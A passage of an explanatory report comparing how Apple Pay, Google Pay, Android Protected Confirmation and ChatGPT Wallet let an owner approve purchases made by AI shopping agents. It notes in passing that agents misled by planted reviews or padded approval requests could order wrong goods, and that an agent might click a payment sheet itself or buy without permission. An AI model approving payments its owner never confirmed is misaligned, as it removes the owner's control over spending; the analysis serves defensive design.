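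Whether the sheet shows the delivery address depends on how the shop collects it. If the shop requests it through the sheet, the owner sees it there and the shop receives it in full after the owner confirms. If the agent has already typed an address into the shop's own form, the shop may not need to ask again, and the sheet may not show one. In both cases the payment token doesn't include the address, so someone who wanted to steal the shoes could redirect the parcel without changing the price or payee.

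### How a shop could bind the whole order

Merchants can cover details such as the size by attaching extra data to the payment request in the applicationData field. Apple suggests an order number or a customer's identity, so that nobody can divert the payment to a different customer. The payment token contains only a SHA-256 hash of this data, a fingerprint that is always 64 hexadecimal characters long. Changing "size 10" to "size 9" produces a completely different hash, and because Apple's signature covers the hash, replacing it would invalidate the signature.

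For the shoe order, the shop's server could save a text listing the model, size, quantity, price and delivery address before the sheet opens, and the app would put the same text in applicationData. After the user confirms, the server would hash its saved text and compare the result with the hash in the token. If a fault or an intruder had changed the size in the meantime, the hashes would differ and the shop should ignore the payment.

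The shop has to put the full order in the field. If it used only the order number, someone could change the size in the shop's database under the same number and the hash would still match. The field is optional, and if the app leaves it empty, the token has no such hash. Apple makes the shop responsible for comparing the hash with the order, and the hash protects nothing if the shop doesn't do so.

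A delivery address is harder to include in applicationData than a size. The shop sets that field in its original request, but doesn't get the full address from the sheet until the owner confirms. It can therefore hash an address it already has, such as one the agent typed into a form, but not one the owner selects on the sheet, which the owner has at least seen.

The buyer sees neither the applicationData nor its hash, so they can't use the field to catch an order that was wrong from the start. If the agent ordered size 9 when the buyer wanted size 10, the shop would hash an order for size 9 and the comparison would succeed. The shop could put the size in a label on the sheet, but Apple's format doesn't link the label to the hash, so a faulty shop app could display "size 10" while hashing "size 9".

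For the owner's approval to cover the size, iOS would have to display a description taken from the same data that it hashes. Apple's security target allows for this, since it lists the amount, the payer and the recipient as the critical elements of a payment and lets Apple and the card issuer define others.

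## How does Google Pay's confirmation differ?

Suppose the owner of the shoe-buying agent has an Android phone and the shop offers Google Pay. The owner again sees a panel with a choice of cards and a button to approve the payment. But the software that draws the panel depends on where the owner is shopping, and what the shop receives depends on how the card is stored. Android also has a separate feature, Protected Confirmation, that comes closer than either wallet to what an agent purchase needs, though very few payment services have tried it.

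### Who draws the sheet

On an iPhone, the operating system draws the payment sheet. In an Android app, the evidence suggests that the Google Pay sheet is drawn by Google Play services, a package of Google software that comes with most Android phones and that Google updates separately from the operating system. Google's *Client reference* describes loadPaymentData, the method an app uses to present the sheet. Google explains that while this method runs, Play services sends messages to the app so the shop can respond to what the buyer does.

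Documentation from Primer, a payment company, supports this reading. A shop's page can open the sheet in a WebView (a browser window built into another app) only if that app has enabled it and the phone has Play services 25.18.30 or later.

As with Apple Pay, the shopping app doesn't draw the sheet. But the sheet, like Apple's, is not a trusted display, because Play services runs on top of Android and malware in control of Android could presumably alter what the sheet shows.

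In a browser on a Windows laptop or an iPhone, the sheet must be web content that Google supplies and the browser displays, because those devices have no Play services. Chrome on an Android phone probably works more like an app. *Which Google Pay 3DS authentication methods does Flow support?*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com, gives desktop browsers and non-Android mobile browsers as examples of where Google Pay can't use a card tied to the phone. This implies that a browser on Android can reach Google's software on the phone, which may then also draw the sheet.

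The difference matters most on a computer, where many agents work. A browser agent may be able to read a sheet in a browser window and click its button, as on any other page. Apple Pay on a Mac would still require the owner's fingerprint or password.

As with Apple Pay, the shop supplies the description of the purchase. Google's *Overview* says the sheet shows the cards saved to the buyer's Google Account and, if the shop requests it, a delivery address. For payments under Europe's customer authentication rules, Google's *Strong Customer Authentication* tells shops to provide their name, the total and the country of their bank. The name appears on the sheet. Google's sample request gives "Example Merchant", a final price of 12.34 and the codes for British pounds and the United Kingdom, but no description of the goods.

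### Two kinds of credential

After the owner approves, Google returns one of two credentials, PAN_ONLY or CRYPTOGRAM_3DS, and each shop decides whether to accept both.

PAN_ONLY uses a card stored in the owner's Google Account. PAN stands for primary account number, the long number on the card. Google (2022) says the payment data include this number and the expiry date, so the shop or its payment processor gets the real card number, which Apple Pay never gives them. PAN_ONLY doesn't need a secret payment key stored on a phone, so it also works from a laptop.

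A card number is weak evidence of who is paying, so Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that these payments require 3D Secure, a system that lets the card's issuer authenticate the buyer online. The issuer might ask the buyer to approve the payment in a banking app or type a code from a text message. If the payment looks low-risk, the issuer can also accept it without asking the buyer anything. Google's guidance on customer authentication is less absolute and tells shops to use 3D Secure "where applicable".

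How the user confirms a PAN_ONLY payment thus depends largely on the bank and the country. In Europe, the owner will often see a second prompt from the bank, which is subject to dynamic linking. Elsewhere, a click on the Google Pay sheet may be the only approval. The bank's prompt may be better confirmation than the click, because an agent running on a laptop can't tap a prompt in a banking app on the owner's phone. A code sent by text message adds much less protection if the agent can read the owner's messages.

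CRYPTOGRAM_3DS is closer to Apple Pay. The Android device stores a token that the issuer supplies as a substitute for the card. The shop receives a device card number and a cryptogram that the device generated. Some card networks add an indicator, which Google tells payment processors to use when they request authorization.

According to Google's FAQ, these payments go through without a further challenge. Checkout.com explains that the issuer can delegate authentication to Google for all later payments on that device. The issuer therefore relies on whatever check Google makes at the time of purchase, presumably the phone's screen lock (fingerprint, face or PIN).

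Android checks these in the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the main processor with its own small operating system. It does some passcode checks in a separate security chip instead. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) says the TEE treats the ordinary Android system as untrusted. As on an iPhone, a code typed on the touchscreen is the weakest of these checks. *Approve Payments Through Dynamic Linking* (2024), a set of slides about banking malware from Bern University of Applied Sciences, describes a typical attack in which malware gets past the lock screen, logs in to the banking app and enters a payment. The malware does this through Android's accessibility features, which let software read the screen and operate it for the user.

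It is less clear where Google Pay keeps the keys for the cryptogram. Android can protect keys in the TEE or in StrongBox, a tamper-resistant chip separate from the main processor. Google's security paper mentions payment keys as an example of what StrongBox can protect, but that example doesn't establish where Google Pay keeps its own. The location may also vary by phone, since many companies make Android phones. Apple, by contrast, says that its devices all keep the keys in the Secure Element.

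Google signs and encrypts the payment data for both credentials, so a shop can detect tampering. In describing the contents, Google mentions card details and, for device tokens, the cryptogram, but not the amount, which Apple's payment token includes. For a PAN_ONLY payment, the link between the approval and the amount therefore seems to depend mainly on 3D Secure. For a device token, it may depend on what each card network puts into the cryptogram.

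A shop can ask how far Google has verified the buyer. The reply contains two true-or-false values, cardHolderAuthenticated and accountVerified. If cardHolderAuthenticated is false, Google tells the shop to make its own risk checks and, where applicable, to use 3D Secure. The values help a shop decide whether to trust the card, but they don't describe the purchase or record what the buyer saw on the sheet.

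Judging by Google's merchant documentation, online Google Pay payments don't involve a physical button. The buyer taps controls on the screen and then completes any identity check. Some Android phones have a fingerprint sensor in the power button, but the phone checks the fingerprint, not whether the button was pressed. Because Google Pay has no equivalent of Apple's double press, an agent that knew the PIN and could tap the screen would face one fewer obstacle than on a Face ID iPhone.

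### A screen that Android cannot redraw

Google had already built a confirmation with a protected button, which Danisevskis (2018) introduced in *Android Protected Confirmation* as part of Android 9. An app supplies a short text, and software in the TEE displays it and waits for the user to accept or refuse. The prompt is a trusted display because even the kernel shouldn't be able to change the text on the screen.

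On the first phones to support Android Protected Confirmation, the Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL, the prompt appeared on a plain white background. The user pressed the power button twice to confirm or volume up to cancel, according to 9to5Google's *Google Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL are the first to support*. The gesture is almost the same as Apple's, but in Google's version the software that detects the press also controls the screen, so malware can't show $84.20 while the user approves $842.00.

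Google's *Protected Confirmation implementation* requires phone makers to ensure that, while the prompt is open, the kernel cannot alter the text, fake the user's response or separate the response from its text. If the phone uses a physical button, no component under the kernel's control may be able to send a signal along the button's wire. If it uses on-screen buttons instead, the TEE must take control of the touchscreen and clear any state that Android may have left in it.

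Other rules give the user a fair chance to read the prompt:

- The prompt ignores all input for at least one second after it opens, so a tap or press meant for something else can't approve it.
- The text must fit on the screen in full, or the phone cancels the transaction.
- No notification may cover the prompt, and an event such as an incoming call that interrupts it counts as no answer.
- The prompt doesn't rotate with the phone, because a compromised system could use rotation to make the buttons or text misleading.

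Google wrote these rules with malware in mind, but several also suit agents well. The one-second delay reduces the risk that an owner who is about to press the button for another reason accidentally approves a prompt the agent has just opened. The padded approval requests that Irshad and colleagues described would fail because the text has to fit on one screen. Google also forbids screen-sharing software from showing the prompt or generating a confirmation, which would block an agent that operates the phone remotely.

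According to Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, the prompt may be unavailable while accessibility services are running. If an agent operates the phone through one of these services, both the agent and its owner could then be unable to approve a purchase. Some people who depend on a screen reader would have the same problem. A shop or bank that wanted their business would need another, weaker way to confirm, and an attacker might be able to force other customers to use it by keeping an accessibility service running on their phones.

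### What the signature covers

A bank needs evidence that a confirmation came from the protected prompt and not from an app that imitates it. A signing key provides this evidence because the phone will use it only to sign a message that the user has confirmed on the protected screen. Google's *Protected Confirmation* describes two pieces of software in the TEE that enforce this restriction. One displays the prompt and issues a cryptographic statement when the user accepts it. The other manages the key and requires that statement before it signs.

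The bank learns about the restriction through key attestation. When the app creates the key, the phone produces a certificate that describes the key's properties, and a chain of certificates links it to a root that the bank trusts, such as one from Google. The bank checks the chain, confirms that the key is marked as requiring a trusted confirmation, and stores the public key. With it, the bank can verify later signatures but can't create them.

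A purchase would then go as follows, with the bank or the shop's server as the party that needs the proof:

1. The server sends the app a nonce for this transaction.
2. The app passes the nonce and the prompt text to the protected software, for example "Pay Example Shoes $84.20 for trail shoes, size 10?"
3. The owner reads the text and double-presses the button.
4. The protected software returns a package with the exact text it displayed and the nonce, and the app has the key sign it.
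5. The server checks the signature, the nonce and the text, and carries out the transaction only if all three are right.

Protected Confirmation fills a gap in Apple Pay, where a shop can hash order data that the buyer never sees. Its signature covers the words the buyer read. If the agent had chosen size 9 and the server wrote the prompt from the cart, the buyer would see "size 9" and could refuse. If someone changed the size after the buyer confirmed, the server could detect that the signed text no longer matched the order.

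The protection applies only to the visible text. The app can put extra data in the package alongside the nonce, and the signature covers that data too. In its training article *Android Protected Confirmation*, Google warns developers never to assume that the extra data matches the prompt, because the user confirmed only the text. An app could display "size 10" and put an order for size 9 in the extra data, and the signature would still be valid. Google advises generating the expected text on the server, with the same code as the app, and comparing it with the text the user confirmed. This also keeps a language model from wording the request.

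Danisevskis went too far in claiming that neither malware nor a compromised operating system could fool the user into authorizing anything, because the text still comes from an app in the ordinary part of the phone. *A UC analysis of Android Protected Confirmation* (Racouchot, Arapinis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the threat with a transfer of $100 to Bob that becomes $500 to Eve. Malware could send the second request to both the bank and the protected screen. The text would match what the bank expected, so the only remaining defence would be the user noticing Eve's name. Protected Confirmation guarantees that the name is displayed, which an ordinary payment sheet can't do on a compromised phone. But neither can reveal a mistake the agent made before the prompt opened.

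### Who used it

At launch, Google listed partners that planned to use Protected Confirmation, including Royal Bank of Canada for transfers between people. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, had shown in a test how a patient could confirm a dose with it. 9to5Google reported then that Google Pay was working to adopt it too. There is no sign that it did, and Google's later instructions for merchants describe payments only in terms of the two credentials.

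The best-documented use in payments is a pilot by the Swiss bank UBS. In *Secure mobile payment transactions enabled by Android Protected Confirmation* (2023), Google said that UBS customers with a Pixel 6 or Pixel 7 would be able to confirm payments and verify online purchases in the bank's Access app, with the key stored in StrongBox. Hiltgen, who helped lead the project for UBS, calls the pilot successful in *Secure Online Identification Enters a New Phase* (2024) and says it clearly showed the feature was practical. The article supports the claim that a bank can build such a confirmation, but it doesn't establish that customers read it, because it gives no figures for how many took part or how often they caught a wrong payment.

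The pilot also shows how Protected Confirmation could work with a wallet that doesn't use it. If a PAN_ONLY payment triggered 3D Secure, the bank could ask for approval in its own app on a protected screen. The agent could fill the cart and click the Google Pay button, but the bank would still wait for the owner's press. *Hardware Protected Confirmation*, Bern University of Applied Sciences' description of the research project behind the pilot, lists 3D Secure confirmations among the intended uses.

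The obstacle was that few phones supported the feature. The Bern researchers noted that only Google had specified and implemented it, even though most smartphones had the necessary hardware. Their demonstration app worked only on the Pixel 3 and later Pixels. A bank would have had to build and maintain a second method for customers with other phones.

In January 2024, Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that Google was considering removing the feature because so few manufacturers had adopted it. The report relied on Mishaal Rahman, an analyst who follows changes to Android's code. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, in the public code of an Android variant, copies a code change that would have marked the feature as deprecated (developers should stop relying on it). It explains that each manufacturer had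 to keep a substantial amount of its own display code in the TEE, which was expensive because manufacturers couldn't share one version.

App developers could also take the easier option of using keys that work only after the user passes a fingerprint, face or PIN check. According to the code change, this is less secure than a trusted display, but far more phones support it. The loss of security is considerable for agent purchases because, although such a key shows that the right person was there, the text that person read came from ordinary software.

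A later change, *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, also copied by OmniROM, withdrew the deprecation. The brief explanation given was that the deprecation had been inadvertent and partial. Google's developer reference page, last updated in February 2026, doesn't mark the feature as deprecated, and the 2026 security paper still lists it as optional. Protected Confirmation therefore remains a documented part of Android. These sources don't establish that the newest Pixels support it, and an app has to check each phone for support before relying on the prompt.

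Its supporters have since sought a common standard. Hiltgen describes a planned collaboration with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in, and the Bern slides argue that the feature needs an international specification independent of any one company's technology. A common standard would address the problem of Google being the only supplier, but it wouldn't by itself remove the cost of writing protected display software for each phone.

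### The four tests applied

The table shows the results of the four tests for both forms of Apple Pay, both Google Pay credentials and Protected Confirmation. The last column lists what an attentive person could learn from the screen, because no device can guarantee understanding.

| Confirmation | Who draws the screen? | Who detects the approving action? | Which details does cryptography bind? | What could the person learn? |
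|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Pay with Face ID | iOS | The Secure Enclave, through a direct link from the button | The amount and the merchant, plus the order if the shop hashes it | The total and the shop's name, and the goods if the shop lists them |
| Apple Pay with Touch ID | iOS or macOS | The Secure Enclave, from a fingerprint scan | The same as with Face ID | The same as with Face ID |
| Google Pay, PAN_ONLY | Play services in Android apps; Google's web content on other systems | Ordinary software, and the bank if it requires a 3D Secure check | Card details; 3D Secure can add the amount and payee | The shop's name and usually the total, and whatever the bank's prompt adds |
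| Google Pay, CRYPTOGRAM_3DS | Play services in Android apps, and probably in Chrome on Android | Ordinary software for the tap; protected software for the identity check | The device card number and cryptogram; coverage of the amount is unclear | The shop's name and usually the total |
| Protected Confirmation | Protected software in the TEE | The same protected software, from a button or the touchscreen | The full prompt text and the nonce | Everything in the prompt, including the goods if the text names them |

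## How can an agent's purchase reach a wallet payment sheet?

A wallet payment sheet opens on the device where the shopper is paying. This is simple if the shopper filled the cart on the same phone, but an agent may be working in a chat window, a laptop browser or a data centre. Suppose the owner again wants the size 10 running shoes, at $84.20 with delivery. The agent can fill the cart in any of these places, but whether the owner ever double-presses the side button to approve the payment depends on how the checkout gets from the agent to the phone.

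### An assistant on the phone

An assistant built into the phone would have the shortest route to a payment sheet, because the phone already has the wallet hardware. Apple released iOS 27 in September 2026 with Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant (Christoffel, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, 2026). Siri AI can use what is on the screen and carry out actions in apps.

When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June, its examples included drafting an email, sharing photos and adding a recipe to the Notes app. The only payment feature in the announcement is in the Camera app, where US users can split a bill with friends through Apple Cash, which is a transfer between people rather than a purchase from a shop.

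The parts needed for a purchase do exist. Developers can define actions in their apps for Siri to run. In Apple Developer Forums' *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer says that an app can make up to ten actions available to Siri even if they don't fit Apple's standard categories. The shoe shop could offer an action that adds shoes to the cart and starts the checkout. The owner would ask Siri for the shoes, Siri would run the action, and the shop's app would have iOS present the Apple Pay sheet. The owner would read the sheet and double-press the button. This sequence is an inference from how the parts work, since Apple's announcement doesn't describe such a purchase.

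A shop that already had the owner's card on file could also bypass the wallet, and its action could place the order without opening a payment sheet. For protecting such actions, Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 training session on attacks against agents, recommends user confirmations and authentication. In the session's sample code, an action that deletes photos requires authentication by default. Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* quotes the session on why it puts fixed rules ahead of defences that depend on a model: the rules' guarantees "are easier to audit and reason about". A purchase action could use the same protection, but the owner would be approving an action in the shop's app, and that approval would not be tied to a card and an amount as it is with Apple Pay.

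Apple may add purchases later. In an April 2026 review of agent payments, the research firm Forrester found no indication that Siri would be able to buy things through Google's shopping protocol, even though Apple had agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. In November, PYMNTS's *Apple Expands Team Building Privacy-First AI Agent* (2026) reported on a job listing in which Apple said it was building an AI agent. The listing doesn't establish that the agent will shop or how its owner would approve a payment.

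### A checkout inside a chat app

OpenAI tried to put the whole purchase inside ChatGPT with Instant Checkout, which launched on 29 September 2025 for single-item purchases from Etsy sellers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT found the products and passed the order to the shop. The person tapped "Buy", confirmed the order, delivery and payment details, and paid with a card on file, another card or an "express payment" option. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in US* names Apple Pay and Google Pay among the additional options. Neither account describes what a buyer saw after choosing Apple Pay or Google Pay.

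OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026. Forrester found that US adoption stayed low from launch to closure. Walmart had said that shoppers bought products sold inside the chat at about a third of the rate of products that linked to its own site.

The closure may have made wallet payment sheets easier to reach. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* now recommends that most shops use an external checkout. ChatGPT shows the shoes, and the person follows a link to pay on the shop's own site. On an iPhone, a shop that accepts Apple Pay can then open the ordinary payment sheet, and the person approves the payment with a double press.

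A shop can also keep the purchase in the chat by offering cards that the customer has already saved with it. The customer picks a card and confirms in ChatGPT, and the shop's server charges the card without using a wallet.

OpenAI is also testing a "ChatGPT payment sheet" with selected marketplaces. ChatGPT draws this panel, not a wallet service. Wallets are payment options inside it. OpenAI's sample request and PayPal's *Agentic Commerce Protocol integration* both list Apple Pay and Google Pay. A buyer who chose Apple Pay would presumably see Apple's own sheet next, but OpenAI's reference doesn't describe that step. ChatGPT Wallet is a separate way to pay.

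Checkout.com's *Accept a payment via ChatGPT* explains who does what when the buyer pays by card:

1. ChatGPT gets the available products from the shop's server.
2. The person chooses one, taps "Buy" and confirms the delivery address.
3. ChatGPT asks the shop's server to open a checkout session, and the server returns the delivery options.
4. The person picks a delivery option.
5. The shop's server calculates the tax and the final price, and ChatGPT displays the total.
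6. The person reviews the total and presses "Pay".
7. ChatGPT collects the card details and obtains a payment token for the shop to charge.

ChatGPT's panel can describe the goods in more detail than a wallet sheet usually does. In OpenAI's sample, the shop sends a canvas backpack's name, description, picture and quantity, and splits the $38.50 total into $30.00 for the backpack, $5.50 for delivery and $3.00 in tax. ChatGPT adds the merchant's name itself, whereas the shop supplies that label on an Apple Pay sheet. If Apple's sheet opened afterwards, the buyer could compare two descriptions displayed by different software. But both would depend on the order the shop's server had prepared, so both could show the wrong size.

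### Google's two checkouts

Google offers two kinds of checkout for agent purchases, which differ in when the person approves. In agentic checkout, the person approves before the agent goes to the shop. Digital Commerce 360's *Google debuts agentic checkout and AI Mode shopping features for the holidays* (2025) lists Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants as the first participants.

To buy the shoes this way, the owner would choose the size and set a target price in Google's price tracker. When the price fell to the target, Google would send a notification and an email asking the owner to confirm the purchase, the payment method and the delivery address. The agent would then buy the shoes on the shop's website with Google Pay. The feature is live, but only for selected merchants in the United States.

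The owner has already approved the purchase, so the agent can finish it without keeping a payment sheet open. To protect the owner, Google makes the purchase fail if the final price is higher than the total they confirmed. But the owner approves before the agent reaches the shop's checkout, so if the agent selected the wrong size there without raising the price, this limit wouldn't catch it.

Google's other checkout uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google launched in January 2026 to let agents exchange product and order data with a shop's systems. The person presses a "Buy" button in Gemini or in AI Mode, the chat version of Google Search, and pays through Google Pay without visiting the shop's site. Google offers the checkout only to selected merchants in the United States, Canada and Australia. According to Forrester, the feature was still in testing when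 the clothing retailer Gap announced in March 2026 that it would support shopping in Gemini.

In the UCP checkout, the person does reach a wallet, but the phone's hardware may contribute little. Google says the checkout currently uses the real card numbers that customers have saved in Google Wallet. In that respect it resembles a PAN_ONLY payment. Google says it may add other forms of payment later.

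### An agent in the user's own browser

An agent can also use a shop's ordinary website through the browser on its user's computer, as Google's auto browse feature does in Chrome. According to 9to5Google, a model in the cloud selects the actions, while the clicking and typing happen on the user's device.

The owner describes the shoes, reviews the agent's plan and clicks "Start Task". The agent then searches, fills the cart and works through the checkout forms. According to 9to5Google, the owner has to press the buy button, but Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says only that the agent "may ask" the user to take over to complete a financial transaction. It also lists buying something without permission among the agent's possible mistakes, so this handover depends on the agent's software working as intended.

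Apple Pay would add a stronger barrier, though how it works depends on the browser. In Safari on a Mac, Apple asks for the owner's fingerprint. If the Mac has no fingerprint sensor, the owner can approve the purchase on an iPhone or Apple Watch that uses the same Apple account. An agent controlling the Mac could click the Apple Pay button and then wait for the owner to approve the purchase.

The Mac sends the purchase to its owner's phone over an encrypted connection that, according to Apple, no other device can read. The two devices must be close together, which they check over Bluetooth. After the owner approves, the phone sends the payment token back to the Mac, which delivers it to the website. The phone never shares the device account number with the Mac.

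Chrome can't use this connection. To use Apple Pay in Chrome, the owner has to scan a code with an iPhone or iPad. Google Pay is easier to open in Chrome, but the agent might be able to click its sheet too.

A purchase could also begin on the owner's laptop, next to a fingerprint sensor, and finish on a computer in a data centre. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, needs the owner's computer to stay awake, but Google says it may continue in a remote browser if the owner shuts the laptop.

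### An agent running a browser in the cloud

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer from the start. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can read pages, click buttons, fill in forms and keep working after the user turns off their device. According to an earlier version of that document, the browser could not sign in or pay, so a task stopped when it reached either step. In the current version, the browser can sign in, and it asks for confirmation in the chat before making a payment.

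To buy the shoes, the agent would fill the cart on the remote computer and pause. The owner would get a request in ChatGPT and could confirm it or take over the browser from a phone or computer. OpenAI warns that some websites block automated browsers and that the user may have to complete the final step.

The owner can't complete that step with the ordinary Apple Pay sheet, because the remote computer has none of the hardware involved. The payment key is in the Secure Element of the owner's iPhone, and the side button is wired to that phone's Secure Enclave. If OpenAI ran the browser on a Mac, the Mac would have its own Secure Enclave but not the owner's fingerprint or cards. The Bluetooth check would also prevent the Mac from passing the purchase to a phone in another city.

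Taking over the browser from an iPhone doesn't solve this, because the phone only acts as a screen and keyboard for the remote computer, where the shop's page is still running. If the owner taps the Apple Pay button, the remote browser receives the tap. The phone has everything it needs to make the payment, but the shop's page can't reach the phone.

Google Pay may be easier to use from a cloud browser, because a PAN_ONLY payment uses a card saved in a Google Account. The owner would presumably have to sign in to that account in the remote browser, since OpenAI's cloud browser doesn't share sign-ins with the owner's browser. The agent would then control a browser with access to the card, and it might be able to click the payment sheet itself, so the owner would give up the protection they wanted from the wallet for convenience.

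### Paying by scanned code

Apple lets people start a payment on a computer without wallet hardware and finish it on an iPhone. Apple (2024) introduced the feature to developers as part of iOS 18. In the demonstration, a presenter clicked the Apple Pay button at a pet shop's checkout, using a non-Safari browser on a computer that wasn't a Mac. The browser displayed a code, and the presenter scanned it with an iPhone and double-clicked the side button to confirm. By October 2024, Apple had released the feature to users.

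Scanning the code moves the checkout to the phone, which then makes an ordinary Apple Pay payment. Ata Distance's blog post *iOS 18 Apple Pay* (2024) notes that, unlike other payments by scanned code, this one uses secure intent for approval and the iPhone's Secure Element. The shop receives the same kind of payment data as it would from a payment in Safari.

Scanning a code with an iPhone is the most promising way to connect a cloud agent to Apple Pay. The agent could click the Apple Pay button in its remote browser and send its owner a picture of the code that appears. The owner would scan it, read the payment sheet on the iPhone and double-press the phone's button to approve. The agent would never control the sheet or the approval, and the remote computer would need no wallet hardware.

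None of these companies documents an agent doing this. Apple's demonstration and user instructions describe a person shopping, clicking the button and scanning the code. OpenAI's guide to its cloud browser and Google's guide to auto browse don't mention the code. This approach might work without any change by Apple, or a shop might block the automated browser before the code appears.

It is also unclear whether the iPhone must be near the computer that displays the code. Apple requires Bluetooth proximity when a Mac passes a payment to an iPhone, but doesn't mention that requirement in its instructions for scanned codes. Apple also says that customers can start from any computer, and many desktop computers have no Bluetooth, so scanning a code probably doesn't require it. That doesn't guarantee that scanning will work when the computer is in a data centre.

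An owner who is following the agent's work on an iPhone can't point that phone's camera at a code on its own screen, so they would need to open the code on a laptop, a tablet or someone else's phone. A tappable link would be more convenient, but Apple's instructions describe only scanning.

After scanning the code, the owner learns little about where the purchase came from. The best account of the steps comes from developers who reported failed payments. In Apple Developer Forums' *Apple Pay on Web scan-to-pay, the service is unavailable* (2025), a developer scanned a code and had to tap an Apple Pay button that appeared in the camera. In Apple Community's *Apple Pay JS v3 in Angular*, another developer reached the next step, an Apple Pay sheet with the correct amount.

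The original page seems to supply the payment request when the phone scans the code. In *Apple Pay Fails in Chrome* on the Apple Developer Forums, a developer watching the browser's network messages saw a response containing the request at that moment. The phone can therefore show the shop's label and total. According to Apple's instructions, the buyer can also change the card, delivery address or contact details before paying.

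Apple doesn't describe anything on the phone that identifies the original browser or computer, or shows whether a person or an agent started the checkout. This hardly matters to someone who has just clicked the button on the laptop in front of them. But the owner of a cloud agent didn't see the checkout begin, so they have to trust that the code belongs to the order the agent described. If the agent sent a code for a different cart at the same shop, the sheet would show the right shop, and only the total or address might reveal the mistake.

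### What a handoff needs

Each route passes the purchase from an agent that can work at any hour to a person who may be asleep or busy, so the cart has to stay the same while the agent waits. OpenAI requires a unique identifier for each checkout session, which lets the shop's server find the same items again when the person presses "Pay". An ordinary website doesn't guarantee that the cart will stay the same, because an item may sell out or the shop may sign the agent out and empty the cart.

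Moving a cart between websites adds another risk. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* announced a cart that would hold products from several shops and let the buyer transfer them to a shop's own site. That would suit an agent well, because the person could pay with any wallet the shop accepts. Google described these checkout features as coming "soon". PYMNTS's *Google Builds a Cart That Shops While You Sleep* adds that the cart can check out by itself once certain conditions are met, which removes the handoff.

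The agent should also determine the final total before it asks its owner to approve the payment. In the ChatGPT sequence, the address comes first, then the delivery option, then the tax and final price, so an agent that asked earlier would be seeking approval for an estimate. An Apple Pay sheet can update the total while it is open. This works for someone choosing a delivery option there, but an owner who arrives only to approve a finished order may miss the change.

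Some products can reach the owner more easily than others. Google's agentic checkout sends both a phone notification and an email. Auto browse shows its notice at the top of the browser, which helps only if the owner is at the computer. ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses until the owner responds. Paying by scanned code also requires an iPhone or iPad and a second screen, so an owner who gets the message on a train may still be unable to pay that way.

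Time limits make a late reply harder to handle. A website needs a merchant session from Apple before it can open an Apple Pay sheet. The blogger satokasotome says in *How Does Apple Pay Ensure Secure Payments?* that this session expires after five minutes and the shop must then request a new one. An agent that fills a cart at 3 a.m. can't leave the sheet open until the owner wakes up. It would do better to save the cart, ask the owner to say when they are ready, and click the Apple Pay button after they reply. If scanned codes have the same limit, the agent would also have to wait until the owner was ready to scan before producing the code.

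Payment tokens for chat checkouts can allow more time. In OpenAI's sample for merchants that handle card details themselves, a token created at 14:30 expires at noon the next day and works only for one shop, one checkout session and amounts up to $50. But the person approves the payment before the merchant's server issues the token, so the longer limit lets the shop charge the card later without giving the person more time to decide.

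## Is a Face ID or passkey check in the agent's own app equivalent?

An agent in a data centre can't easily open a payment sheet on its owner's phone. The company that runs the agent can instead send the approval request to its own app, where the owner reads the order and passes a Face ID check. This feels much like Apple Pay to the owner, but what the check proves depends on how the app uses the result, which the owner can't see.

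### How ChatGPT Wallet takes a payment

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its "dots", which are personal AI agents. It is open to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who are at least 18 and have an eligible US card. The owner adds a card once. If a dot then finds the $84.20 running shoes, the purchase goes through these steps, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026):

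1. The owner reviews the items, the total and the selected card.
2. The owner approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
3. The approval creates a record of what the owner authorised the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The shop charges the substitute number, and the charge reaches the owner's real card.

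The order of these steps protects the owner because the network issues the number only after the approval. A dot misled by a planted review can fill a cart but has nothing to pay with, whereas an agent in a browser with a saved card already has a way to pay.

After the approval, the protection depends on what limits the network puts on the number. Shops can accept the wallet with their existing systems because it supplies the card number, security code and expiry date that an ordinary checkout form requires. If the number works only at the shoe shop and only up to $84.20, a misled agent can't do much else with it. Without those limits, the number approved for the shoes could be used to buy something else. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the substitute number but mentions no such limits. Visa said before the launch that the tokens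 in its partnership with OpenAI are "bound to specific agents and use cases". That should make a stolen number harder to use, but a use case may cover more than one amount or one shop.

A shop may also refuse a purchase that the owner has approved. OpenAI warns that websites may unintentionally block agents and that fraud systems may flag their purchases. It asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. The signature helps a shop identify the agent but doesn't show whether the owner approved the order.

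### Who draws the review screen?

OpenAI almost certainly draws the approval screen. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces a frame from OpenAI's launch video that shows a ChatGPT Wallet purchase awaiting approval. Neither Constantin nor Pogorelec mentions a handover to Apple Pay, Google Pay or a bank's app at that step. The phone's operating system would still draw the Face ID prompt, which is separate from the list of items.

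The source of the list is harder to establish. In OpenAI's separate checkout inside ChatGPT, the shop's server supplies the list. ChatGPT Wallet is meant to work with shops' existing checkouts, and many of those shops presumably don't send OpenAI a structured order. When they don't, some software has to read the items and total from the checkout page.

If ordinary code reads the purchase details, the confirmation screen resembles the card that Irshad and colleagues proposed. If the agent's language model writes those details, a misled agent can repeat its mistake on the screen. Simulations by Kodathala and colleagues suggest the difference could be large. OpenAI also asks businesses to upload product feeds, according to Constantin. A feed could help the app check a product's name and price, but it wouldn't show which size the agent had put in the cart.

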